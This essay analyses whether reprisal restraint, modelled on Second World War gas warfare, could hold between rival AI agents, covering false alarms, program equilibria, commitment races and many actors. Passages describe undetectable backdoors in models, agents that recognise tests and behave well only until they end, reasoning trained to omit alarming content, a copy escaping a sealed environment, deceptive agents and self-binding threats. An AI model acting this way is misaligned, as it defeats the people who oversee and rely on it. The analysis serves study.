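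Without communication, the players cooperated about a quarter of the time at every speed. With two minutes of chat before each game, they cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, and speed made a difference. At the middle speed, cooperation lasted an average of 5.9 rounds before the first defection, compared with 2.9 at the fastest speed and 3.1 at the slowest. After accounting for game length, a statistical test still showed more cooperation overall at the middle speed, but no clear difference between the middle and fastest speeds in how long cooperation lasted before the first defection. The predicted harm from speed therefore appeared among real players, but in this experiment a short conversation had a much larger effect on cooperation.

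### More decisions, more false alarms

Even a very reliable system can make too many mistakes if it decides often enough. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes once in every million decisions that its rival has broken the restraint, and retaliates without checking. The restraint would last about 2,700 years on average at one decision a day, but only about 17 minutes at a thousand decisions a second.

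This comparison assumes that each decision carries an independent chance of error. An agent that reads the same sensor image a thousand times does not have a thousand independent chances to misread it, so the real difference would usually be smaller. But a faster agent will normally also use newer evidence, and some of it will be misleading.

Frequent false alarms also reduce the reward for holding back. This example assumes that a mistaken reprisal ends the peace for good and that the discount rate is still 5 per cent a month. If such a mistake happens once in ten years on average, a side that holds back can expect about 14 per cent of the loss it would suffer if permanent reprisals began today. If it happens once a month, the figure is 95 per cent. The side then has little to lose by attacking and may prefer to strike before the rival's next mistake.

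Germany nearly retaliated with gas by mistake after the Kassel raid of October 1943, when officials took discoloured bodies for gas victims. Doctors had time to correct them because a gas attack took time to prepare. An AI system that retaliated within a second of the first report would have acted before doctors could correct the error.

SIPRI judges that at the end of 1939 each major belligerent suspected its enemies of being ready to start a gas war, though none was. They responded by building up stocks over the next two years, which was wasteful but left time for the suspicion to prove false.

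Delay also gave governments time to reject proposals made in anger. When German flying bombs began to hit London in June 1944, some in Britain proposed using gas on the launching sites. Others objected that this would take aircraft away from the invasion of France, and General Eisenhower was firmly against it. After the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels demanded nerve gas attacks on the British, but these did not happen either. SIPRI mentions reports that Germany issued orders to use gas in Normandy and then withdrew them. If those reports are right, the delay between giving the orders and carrying them out left time to withdraw them.

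### Machines in simulated crises

Analysts have long worried that automated forces could escalate a crisis before anyone understood it. *Algorithmic Stability*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fear that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause inadvertent escalation.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) described an early wargame run by the research organisation RAND. They reported that the speed of the game's autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. They recommended more games, and suggested that analysts could better understand future failures by studying past cases in which autonomous systems had mistakenly attacked friendly forces or civilians. Human players had to imagine how such systems would behave, so the game is better evidence of what experts feared in 2020 than of what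 today's AI agents would do.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame with AI players in which two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute entered a military crisis. They conclude that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from. This matters for arguments about speed because its training, its instructions or the game's options might lead an AI player to escalate, however long it has to think. A better test of speed would keep the crisis and the players the same and vary only how often the players could act, as Friedman and Oprea did with their students.

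### Faster checks and deliberate delays

Defenders of fast systems can reply that a fast agent can also check for false alarms quickly. To preserve 2,700 years of peace at a thousand decisions a second, its checks could miss only about one false alarm in 86 million. Four independent checks could achieve this even if each missed one false alarm in a hundred.

The checks are hard to make independent. Suppose one false alarm in a hundred passes every check because of a shared flaw, such as a faulty sensor they all rely on. The average peace then lasts at most about 28 hours, however many checks the agent adds. Having several copies of the same model review the evidence may help little, since the copies will tend to make the same mistakes.

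Some checks also depend on work the agent cannot speed up. It may be able to search its own records in a fraction of a second, but it may still have to wait for someone to inspect a damaged machine, question a witness or, as at Kassel, examine a body.

Deliberate delay is therefore attractive, and need not weaken the threat much. A week of checking would fit within even the shorter of the two earlier limits, which was ten weeks. In the contest where both sides discount the future by 5 per cent an hour, that limit shrinks to a little over two hours, which is still ample time for most of what software can check.

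In their 2019 experiment, Bigoni and colleagues found some evidence that players see the value of waiting. At the fastest speed, 18.5 per cent of chats included talk of leniency, such as promising not to react to a single bad price, compared with 9.5 per cent at the middle speed and 4.8 per cent at the slowest. At the two faster speeds, cooperation lasted longer when players talked about leniency. But they could not enforce their promises, and those who made them may have been more cooperative anyway, so waiting may not have caused the longer cooperation.

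Delaying a reply is much riskier for a side that might lose its means of replying while it waits. That side has a reason to shorten its delay in a crisis, and a rival that expects this has a reason to strike sooner. A waiting period also encourages small breaches if the rival can watch the evidence build up and stop just before it would justify a reply, the problem Sannikov and Skrzypacz identified.

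Separating defence from reprisal is part of the answer. An agent that suspects an intrusion can cut the connection at once and take a day to decide whether to retaliate. If the alarm is false, it can restore the connection, but it may be unable to undo a reprisal.

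## Could rival AI systems verify each other by reading code?

Britain and Germany had to guess at each other's gas stocks and war plans. Rival AI systems might do better, because an agent that runs as software can show its code to a rival. The rival could then work out how the agent would behave before either had acted, instead of waiting for a breach and trying to trace it.

### Restraint that depended on mistakes

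Overestimates of enemy stocks added to the fear of retaliation, so better knowledge would not always have strengthened the wartime restraint. The Americans still feared large-scale Japanese gas attacks in July 1945, but a 1946 American evaluation cited by SIPRI put Japan's total at only about 7,500 tons of chemical agents. The United States had about 135,000 tons. The Germans found charcoal with an unfamiliar treatment in captured Allied gas masks and suspected a new class of weapon, but the Allies had treated it only because they were worried about hydrogen cyanide.

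In the earlier model, cutting the expected loss from four times the gain to a quarter of it raised the chance of a reprisal needed to deter an attack from 0.2 to 0.8. An inspector's report could have the same effect. For Germany in 1944, the change would have been smaller than in the model because the Allies, though they had no nerve agents, had mustard gas and the bombers to deliver it. For the United States in 1945, the change could have been large.

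Some mistakes had the opposite effect. Allied intelligence often received reports of remarkable new German chemical agents but mostly doubted them. It had no confirmation of nerve gas until Allied troops captured tabun weapons in April 1945. Accurate inspection would therefore have given Germany less to fear and the Allies more. SIPRI thinks Germany's large early stockpile probably reflected a mistaken view of its enemies' interest in gas, so inspection might also have slowed the build-up of stocks.

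Inspection would weaken restraint between AI systems in the same way if one side was bluffing or the other was too frightened. But a rival's code, unlike a stockpile, may also show how it would respond to an attack. That would allow a kind of restraint that wartime governments did not have.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study this possibility with program games. Each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the others' code before choosing an action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only its own program.

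The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The table uses the payoffs from Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), with cooperation labelled "hold back" and defection labelled "attack". A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two sides meet once and choose without seeing each other's code, both attack and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

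In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that changes this result. The program compares the rival's code with its own, holds back if the two are identical and attacks if they differ. If both sides submit it, both get 3. If only one side submits it, the other is attacked and gets at most 1, so neither side gains by switching to a different program. Others had found similar programs in the 1980s.

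If Germany had gassed the Normandy beaches, it would have had up to two days before Allied bombers retaliated. In the program game, a program that cheats never collects the 4 points, because its rival reads its code and attacks at the same moment. Restraint can therefore hold even in a single encounter, where the threat of later retaliation would be useless.

But the arrangement breaks very easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding one comment to a copy's code, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to make the original attack the copy. Rival states or firms would be unlikely to write identical programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". A program could carry a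 list of acceptable rivals, but its designers would have to think of every one in advance.

### Proofs and simulations

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which responds to what a rival's code does rather than how it is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the rival will hold back against it. It holds back if it finds one and attacks otherwise. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no rival can attack it while it holds back.

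The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each will hold back only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular. The answer follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement "FairBot holds back against FairBot".

1. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and hold back, which makes P true.
2. This follows from FairBot's code, so the logical system can prove the whole sentence "if P has a proof, then P is true".
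3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove that sentence can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both hold back.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different systems of logic. The result also holds for programs that limit the length of the proofs they check, since a real program has to stop searching at some point, if that limit is high enough.

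FairBot also spares a program that always holds back, although it could attack that program without retaliation. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot holds back only if it can prove that the rival will hold back against it and that the rival would attack a program that always attacks, so it spares only those who would retaliate. Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China behaved in much the same way, so even perfect code reading would not necessarily protect anyone who could not or would not retaliate.

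Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced proof with simulation. If each program always ran the other before choosing, the simulations would never end. To avoid this, his program holds back without running its rival in a small share of cases, say 5 per cent. In the rest, it runs the rival's program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain holds back, and every earlier one copies it.

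The drawback is that the program will sometimes hold back against a rival that always attacks. With the payoffs above, that rival can expect 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, which is still far below the 3 it would get by holding back. Attacking gives the rival a higher expected payoff only if the program skips the check more than two-thirds of the time.

The two sides do not have to agree on a method. Oesterheld later proved that his simulating program and FairBot hold back against each other, as do several related programs, including a slightly adjusted PrudentBot. Only the program that looks for exact copies is incompatible with the rest. Rival developers could therefore write their code separately and still both hold back, provided each could analyse the other's program.

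### Which bargains code can support

In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Kalai and colleagues studied players who can make binding promises conditional on each other's promises and can use a shared random draw. They showed that such players can sustain any outcome that is jointly possible and gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to punish it.

In the example, each side can guarantee itself 1 point by attacking, so the sides could sustain mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3 points. They could also sustain a bargain in which both hold back half the time and only A attacks the other half, which gives A 3.5 points and B 1.5. Programs that always attack are also an equilibrium. Readable code makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, and two agents committed to different bargains could still fight.

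The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) dropped that assumption in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In their main example, two countries dispute a territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. It thinks a strong army is unlikely, so it offers less than a strong country would accept. If the second country is strong, it goes to war.

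The strong country could let inspectors see its army, but it also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't attack either place with only an even chance of being right. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also find out where the weak point is. The strong country therefore refuses inspection, and the two countries fight a war that inspection could have prevented.

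Germany had a weak point of this kind. The rubber in its gas masks hardened in the cold, which would have left its soldiers almost defenceless against a winter gas attack. A Soviet inspector sent to count German gas shells might well have noticed this weakness.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for each agent to reveal its secrets only to a rival whose program will reveal its own and keep to the agreed bargain. A rival with any other program learns nothing and faces punishment. They proved that agents with this ability can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse. They also wrote a program, based on Oesterheld's, that comes close to this result. If it skips its checks 1 per cent of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

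Clifton's suggestion that rivals inspect copies of each other would then work roughly as follows. Each agent puts a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment, where the copies read each other's full code but can't act on anything outside. They report back only what the agents have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes its contents. No mediator has to judge the dispute, but both sides must trust the sealed environment, and a copy that could escape it would take the rival's secrets with it.

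Such tools could also make bluffing harder for agents that never use them. Economists have found that, under a range of conditions, players who can prove what they hold end up acting as if everyone had disclosed everything, because they treat silence as an admission of weakness. If the Allies had had a safe and trusted way to prove to Germany that they had nerve agents, failing to use it would have suggested that they had none. The effect weakens when disclosure has drawbacks, such as exposing a weak point, because strong players then also have a reason to stay silent.

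### Neural networks are not readable programs

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, but a modern AI agent depends on a neural network, a large collection of numbers set by training. Nobody wrote down the rules it follows. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing a model's source code may be impractical.

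Proving how programs will treat one another is hard even when the programs are tiny. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to work out how about a dozen such programs would treat one another. The work took two months and about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. Some pairings remain unsettled because they depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

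A developer might also hide something on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build a model that behaves normally until it receives an input altered with a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only query the model cannot practically find an input that exposes the backdoor. For some simpler kinds of model, even an inspector with the whole network and its training data cannot tell the backdoor is there.

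Suppose such hidden changes let each side make its program take any action without altering what the rival sees. A side that has promised restraint can then swap in a program that attacks, and the rival, noticing no difference, will still hold back. Duclaux and colleagues proved that in this case the only stable outcomes in program equilibrium (leaving aside random choices of program) are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both sides attack. Hidden backdoors would therefore cancel the benefit of reading code, but not the older fear of reprisal, which the belligerents relied on in the Second World War.

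Rivals could test each other's agents instead of reading their code, but an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against this by hiding from each program whether it is running for real or inside another program's simulation. This is easy to arrange in a mathematical game, but an agent with access to the news, a clock and its own past messages would be much harder to fool.

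Even a perfect reading of an agent's code would not show whether that code controls the agent. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation describes two robots that play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but the program's output may not match the button the robot presses. A state could likewise show inspectors a peaceful agent and run a different one the next day, or keep a second agent that the inspectors never see.

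### Experiments and tools from 2025 and 2026

Language models offer a way to read code without a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code for 239 strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time after they scrambled every name. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

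Newer models would probably score higher. But at an error rate of 12 per cent, two agents whose mistakes were independent would both read each other correctly only about 77 per cent of the time. Those strategies were also short and written by people who were not trying to deceive the reader.

In a second experiment, agents built on the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Over ten rounds, the agents could revise their programs after seeing the rival's code from the previous round. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried more tricks but did not do much better than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging, although the agents saw their rivals' real code, which an armed rival might not provide.

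The agents' programs read the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. They relied instead on what had happened in earlier rounds, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple rules of answering like with like. Code reading may therefore matter most between rivals with little relevant history, such as two AI systems that have never used their worst weapons against each other.

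Partial knowledge can sometimes be enough. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs that received only clues about which program they faced. They measured transparency from 0, where the clues were useless, to 1, where they identified the opponent exactly. They also varied how sure a program had to be that its opponent deserved cooperation.

With clues about behaviour, programs that needed to be 50 per cent sure could sustain full cooperation at a transparency of 0.14 or more. When they needed to be 80 per cent sure, no population reached full cooperation at 0.47, but every population did at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about the unsolved question of proof lengths. But an agent that could lose a city by trusting the wrong rival has good reason to demand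 near-certainty, and that would require far more transparency than anyone can now get from a neural network.

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a rival could read that instead of the network, but it may leave out some of what shapes the agent's choice. A developer who expected a rival to read this reasoning would have a motive to train the agent to omit anything alarming, or might do so unintentionally by training it to pass inspections.

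Ordinary software is easier to verify because its instructions are explicit and people can prove things about them. AI agents may greatly reduce the work of writing such proofs, since they wrote most of the ones that Duclaux and colleagues needed. A rival can run the proof checker itself, so it does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof. But each proof covers only the property it states, such as the absence of a certain kind of memory error for inputs up to a certain size, and none of them shows what a neural network will decide to do.

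Rivals might therefore have more success verifying the software around an agent than reading the agent itself. Suppose every command to a dangerous system has to pass through a small gatekeeper program, which blocks an attack unless the other side has attacked first. Both sides could read that program and check proofs about it, much as in the program games. They would still need to confirm that the gatekeeper was the program running and that it could recognise an attack correctly. They would also need to know that the agent had no other way to do harm, which would mean inspecting computers, networks and equipment as well as code.

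## Do firmer commitments make threats safer?

A gatekeeper program that strikes only after the other side has struck is a firmer commitment than wartime governments could make. They threatened to answer gas with gas, but a president or prime minister still had to give the order and could decide not to.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) explained how giving up a choice can strengthen a bargainer. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller's best way to avoid this choice is to pay the third person to cancel the bet.

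A threat needs this kind of binding when the threatener would not want to carry it out. A state that says it will fight if attacked is mostly describing what it would want to do anyway. But if it threatens massive retaliation for a small encroachment, its rival knows it would rather not follow through.

By 1944 Churchill's threat to Germany closely matched the Allies' incentives. If Germany had gassed the Normandy beaches, the Allies would have had good reason to use their command of the air in reply. The threat was therefore credible even though Churchill had promised a reply only "if we are satisfied" that Hitler had used gas, which left him room for judgement. Japan, however, ignored Roosevelt's 1942 threat over gas attacks in China and went unpunished. Carrying out that threat would have meant starting a wider gas war over attacks on someone else's troops.

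Schelling warned that loopholes weaken a threat, because the rival can foresee that both sides will want to escape the consequences if it fails to deter. But loopholes also kept small breaches from escalating. According to SIPRI, Japan was prepared to overlook minor Allied use of gas to avoid a general gas war. If Roosevelt had been unable to go back on his word, his threat would have been more frightening, but a gas war would have followed if Japan had still ignored it.

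An AI agent might be able to give up this freedom completely by altering its own code or by building a successor whose only goal was to carry out the threat. Such a successor would be harder to buy off than the third person in the house sale. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations had a simple, universal way to commit themselves, and software might provide one.

Firmer commitments would strengthen reprisal restraint, but only to a limited degree. In the earlier example, where each of the three steps to a reprisal was 80 per cent likely, binding the victim to respond raises the chance of a reprisal only from about 51 to 64 per cent, because the victim still has to notice the breach and trace it. The binding commitment would also prevent anyone from calling off the reprisal if the victim blamed the wrong party.

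### Pledges to reply and demands for concessions

When one side pledges to answer first use in kind, its rival only has to keep holding back to avoid retaliation. Both sides can make this pledge and keep it at the same time, indefinitely. Hitler told the Reichstag on 1 September 1939 that Germany would use gas against anyone who fought with it. Churchill and Roosevelt later made similar pledges, and in February 1944 Japan declared that it would not use gas provided Allied troops also refrained.

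Schelling added that a threat of destruction may deter only if it implies a promise to spare a rival who complies. Roosevelt's statement of June 1943 included that promise, since he ruled out using gas unless the enemy used it first. SIPRI thinks such declarations also restrained the governments that made them. Anyone in Britain who wanted to use gas first would have had to wait for a reason good enough to change Churchill's mind. An AI agent that bound itself to retaliate, but not to refrain from attacking first, would reassure its rival much less.

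A defensive pledge can sound like a threat. In 1940 and 1941 Churchill avoided announcing that Britain would retaliate, because he feared Germany would think Britain meant to use gas first. When he announced the policy in 1942, Germany accused him of planning to use gas first.

A threat meant to extract a concession is less stable, because the rival must give something up to satisfy it. The threatened harm may have nothing to do with the dispute. Schelling's example is a negotiation over tariffs on cheese and cars, in which one country threatens a punitive tariff on some other product. An AI agent might similarly threaten to damage a rival's power supply unless the rival handed over some of its computers. If both sides bind themselves to demand the larger share of the same computers, at least one must accept less than it demanded or they must fight.

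The gas precedent offers very little evidence about such threats. SIPRI cites one weak example, a London newspaper report from May 1942 that German military commentators were suggesting Germany would be justified in using gas unless Britain gave up phosphorus bombs. To extort anything serious this way, Germany would have had to convince the Allies that it would start a gas war and accept retaliation.

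An agent that could bind itself to carry out a threat could make the threat believable, even if carrying it out would harm both sides. If a rival pledged reprisal only after the agent had bound itself, the pledge would come too late to deter it. As Schelling observed, threatening someone who is already committed only makes the shared disaster certain. The rival has to make its pledge before the agent commits, so two rivals who understand this both have a reason to hurry.

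### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, set out where this hurry could lead. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how their present options came about. It runs as follows:

1. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if giving in costs less than the threatened harm, unless it worries enough about its reputation.
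2. Others can therefore gain by committing to threats or demands before it does. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.
3. Each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, because afterwards it will be the one to give way.
4. Committing early means committing with little knowledge and little thought.
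5. If both commit without seeing the other's commitment, they may bind themselves to a fight that neither wanted.

An agent that has already worked out what its rival will commit to is in the second driver's position, even if the rival has not acted yet.

Kokotajlo gives an example in which two agents, A and B, both mean well. Each binds itself to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One thinks a fair deal is the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose they are dividing ten computers and B can use only five. The Nash solution gives each side five, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A the use of six and two-thirds and B three and a third. If each side has adopted the rule that favours it, each sees a request the other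 considers fair as bullying, and they go to war.

Faster communication does not fully solve the problem. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by post, where an offer binds the sender as soon as he signs it. If their letters cross, they may be stuck with incompatible positions. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the same accident between two AI systems. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, and by then both have locked a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Program equilibrium does not remove the danger either, since each side must choose its program before it sees the other's.

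People face similar temptations, but they can seldom bind themselves so firmly. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she could not make the threat binding. He does not claim that disastrous commitments are the most likely outcome, and he is not certain that the problem is big.

### How often would hard demands collide?

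In a small game that illustrates the odds, two agents, A and B, each bind themselves to a moderate or a hard demand without seeing the other's choice. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B is moderate | B is hard |
|---|---|---|
| A is moderate | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| A is hard | 8, 2 | −10, −10 |

If A could show B a binding hard demand before B chose, B would settle for 2 and they would not clash. The danger comes from choosing blind. Let p be the probability that the rival is hard. An agent can then expect:

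moderate demand: 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p

hard demand: 8(1 − p) − 10p = 8 − 18p

Hard and moderate demands do equally well when p is 0.2. A hard demand does better if rivals are hard less often than that, and a moderate one does better if they are hard more often. So when each side is hard with probability 0.2, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and they clash 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the time.

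If each side loses 100 in a clash instead of 10, a hard demand is worth 8 − 108p. The balance then comes at a p of about 0.029, and clashes fall to about 0.08 per cent, which makes them about 49 times as rare as before.

In general, if each side loses C in a clash, the balance is at p = 3/(5 + C). Each side's expected loss is the chance of a clash multiplied by C.

| Cost of a clash to each side | Chance that each side is hard | Chance of a clash | Expected loss to each side |
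|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 30% | 9% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 2.9% | 0.08% | 0.08 |

Making a mild punishment somewhat harsher increases the expected loss, because the added caution does not make up for the extra damage. Once the punishment's severity passes 5, making it harsher reduces the expected loss. This fits Schelling's remark that a threat can be too large to deter only if its size makes people doubt it, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works.

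The result depends on each agent judging the other correctly. Suppose a clash is worth −100 to each agent, and each believes that the other is hard only 2 per cent of the time. A hard demand then looks worth 5.84 and a moderate one 4.94, so both choose the hard demand and both lose 100. Clifton gives this kind of double mistake as an example of how rational agents could end up in a conflict that both would rather avoid. If the mistake is equally common however bad a clash would be, the harsher punishment produces the greater expected loss once the mistake occurs in about one encounter in 280. Two AI systems that have never dealt with each other could easily misjudge each other that often.

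Harsher punishment also fails to deter when someone else suffers it. Suppose each agent loses 10 in a clash but the people around them lose 1,000. The agents still clash 4 per cent of the time, because their own payoffs have not changed, and those people lose an average of 40 per encounter. Wartime leaders feared for their own cities, but an AI agent might not care much about any city. Clifton warns that a conflict terrible for people need not be bad by the agents' own standards.

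He adds that small improvements in credibility could increase the total damage, even if perfect credibility would remove some other causes of conflict. An agent whose threats are more believable may make more of them, and some will still fail, so the agent will have to carry them out.

### Can capable agents avoid the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objects that a sound agent would not reward a rival for committing first. Suppose an agent and its rival have $10 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. If the agent thinks $5 each is fair and the rival demands $6, the agent should accept slightly less than five-sixths of the time. The rival then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for half. Committing earlier doesn't help the rival, because the chance of acceptance depends only on the size of the demand.

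Under the same policy in the game above, a side resists a hard demand slightly more than one time in six when a clash means a loss of 10. When the loss is 100, resisting slightly more than one time in 36 is enough. Differences over fairness become much less dangerous, because a modest disagreement leads to an occasional failure instead of certain war.

But the policy discourages only rivals that expect to face it. A rival that has already bound itself to a hard demand, expecting everyone to yield, will not back down. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that Yudkowsky's proposal is not enough, because each side still has a reason to fix its demand before it knows the other's. It also says that aggressive demands are unlikely to be the norm, since more kinds of agent will accept fair ones. Kokotajlo worries that a race to commit first would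 push agents to commit while they were still too inexperienced to see this.

An updateless agent uses its starting beliefs to work out which plan would do best across all the situations it might meet, and keeps to that plan after it learns which situation it is in. If its plan is to refuse extortion, it will refuse even when giving in would now leave it better off. In a discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky defended this approach by arguing that such an agent never needs to fear information, because it responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted.

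Soto replied that the agent must still decide in advance which information may change its behaviour. If it adapts to whatever its rival has committed to, the rival can exploit it, but if it refuses to adapt, it may fight needlessly. The best balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and two agents with different initial beliefs may choose plans that clash. Greater intelligence may not help. Soto compares the problem to beating a copy of oneself at the board game Go, which does not get easier as one gets better.

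*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an agent need not hurry to commit, because it can think for as long as it likes provided it does not look at its rival's commitment before making its own. The argument is mainly about artificial superintelligences (ASIs) so far apart that they know each other only through simulation. Two rivals on the same networks would find it harder not to look, since one could announce its demand to the other.

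The same essay proposes punishments that grow with the size of the disagreement. Two agents divide a pie, and each demands 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the 49 per cent its own demand leaves, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. Both end up with 47 per cent, a small loss. But under the same rule, the two successors that each demanded 60 per cent would end up with only 20 per cent each.

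Within days, the essay's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent might do better by planning to give way to any rival that bound itself without knowing about this exception. The exception could not have encouraged such a rival to bind itself, but agents that had not thought the matter through would then benefit from being stubborn, and the race could start again. The author kept a narrower claim, that graded punishments can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

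Agents could also plan for conflicts between their commitments. Clifton suggests commitments in layers, so that if two demands are incompatible, both sides move to a second bargaining procedure, and to a third if that fails. DiGiovanni studies agreements that leave every side better off whatever its original bargaining strategy was. For example, the rivals might agree to simulate the war and honour the result, or use surrogate goals to redirect threats at something harmless.

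These agreements work best if making conflict less harmful does not lead anyone to bargain harder. In the game above, cutting the loss from a clash from 10 to 5 would halve the expected loss, from 0.4 to 0.2, if each side still made hard demands 20 per cent of the time. If both sides raised that to 30 per cent in response, the expected loss would rise to 0.45. DiGiovanni therefore looks for ways to keep an agent's demands what they would have been without the agreement. He expects advanced AI systems to use such agreements by default, but worries that a crude early commitment could rule them out, since an agent already bound to fight a real war when refused cannot later agree to a simulated one.

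## Can restraint hold among many actors?

Pledges, demands and exchanges of code are easiest to analyse between two rivals. Dozens of states fought in the Second World War, but with gas it was almost a contest between two sides. In January 1942, 26 governments at war with the Axis signed the Declaration by United Nations and promised not to make a separate peace. Only a few states on either side could have fought a serious gas war, and the strongest Allied powers made threats to protect their partners as well as themselves. Churchill's pledge covered the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt's warning of June 1943 treated gas used against any of the Allies as gas used against the United States.

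### Threats made on behalf of others

These pledges linked theatres of war thousands of miles apart. Japan feared that if Germany used gas first, American gas would fall on Japan. Germany had similar reason to fear a Japanese gas attack in the Pacific, which would have weakened the Allies' case for holding back in Europe. Each partner therefore had a stake in the other's restraint. The same was true of the Allies, since worry about British cities helped hold the Americans back in the Pacific.

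An ally's pledge to retaliate can deter an attacker who doubts it. In the earlier model, where the loss from a reprisal was four times the gain from first use, a 20 per cent chance of a prompt reprisal was enough to deter. Suppose a weak state has only a 10 per cent chance of retaliating itself, but has an ally that would retaliate half the time. The chance that at least one of them retaliates is 55 per cent.

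Deterrence was weakest in China. In 1942 Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan kept using gas there. Japan ignored the threat and he never carried it out, though most of Japan was still out of reach of American bombers. Two years later, Japan was fighting American troops in the Mariana Islands, in a battle that its army and navy expected to be decisive. According to SIPRI, the Army General Staff asked for permission to start using gas there, and General Tojo, the prime minister, refused. The contrast proves little by itself, because American troops were also better protected against gas than Chinese troops. But it is what we would expect if Japan took a country's threats to retaliate for attacks on its own troops more seriously than threats made on behalf of an ally.

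Hitler had similar doubts about the Allies' solidarity. According to Speer, Hitler mused about using gas against the Soviet advance and speculated that Britain and the United States would accept it, because by then they too wanted the Soviet army stopped. Nobody tested this guess, but it shows how a pledge between partners can lose its deterrent effect once an enemy thinks the partners' interests have diverged.

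### One breach among fifty

Suppose each actor has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the restraint in any year, independently of the others, and a single breach ends it for everyone. With two actors, the restraint has a 0.99², or 98 per cent, chance of surviving the year. With fifty, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Over ten years, the chances fall to 82 per cent with two actors and less than 1 per cent with fifty. For fifty actors to be as safe as two, each would have to reduce its risk to about 0.04 per cent a year.

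The actors may not be independent. If many of them use the same AI model, they will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. For a given risk per actor, this raises the chance of a year without any breach, but also the chance that many actors break the restraint together.

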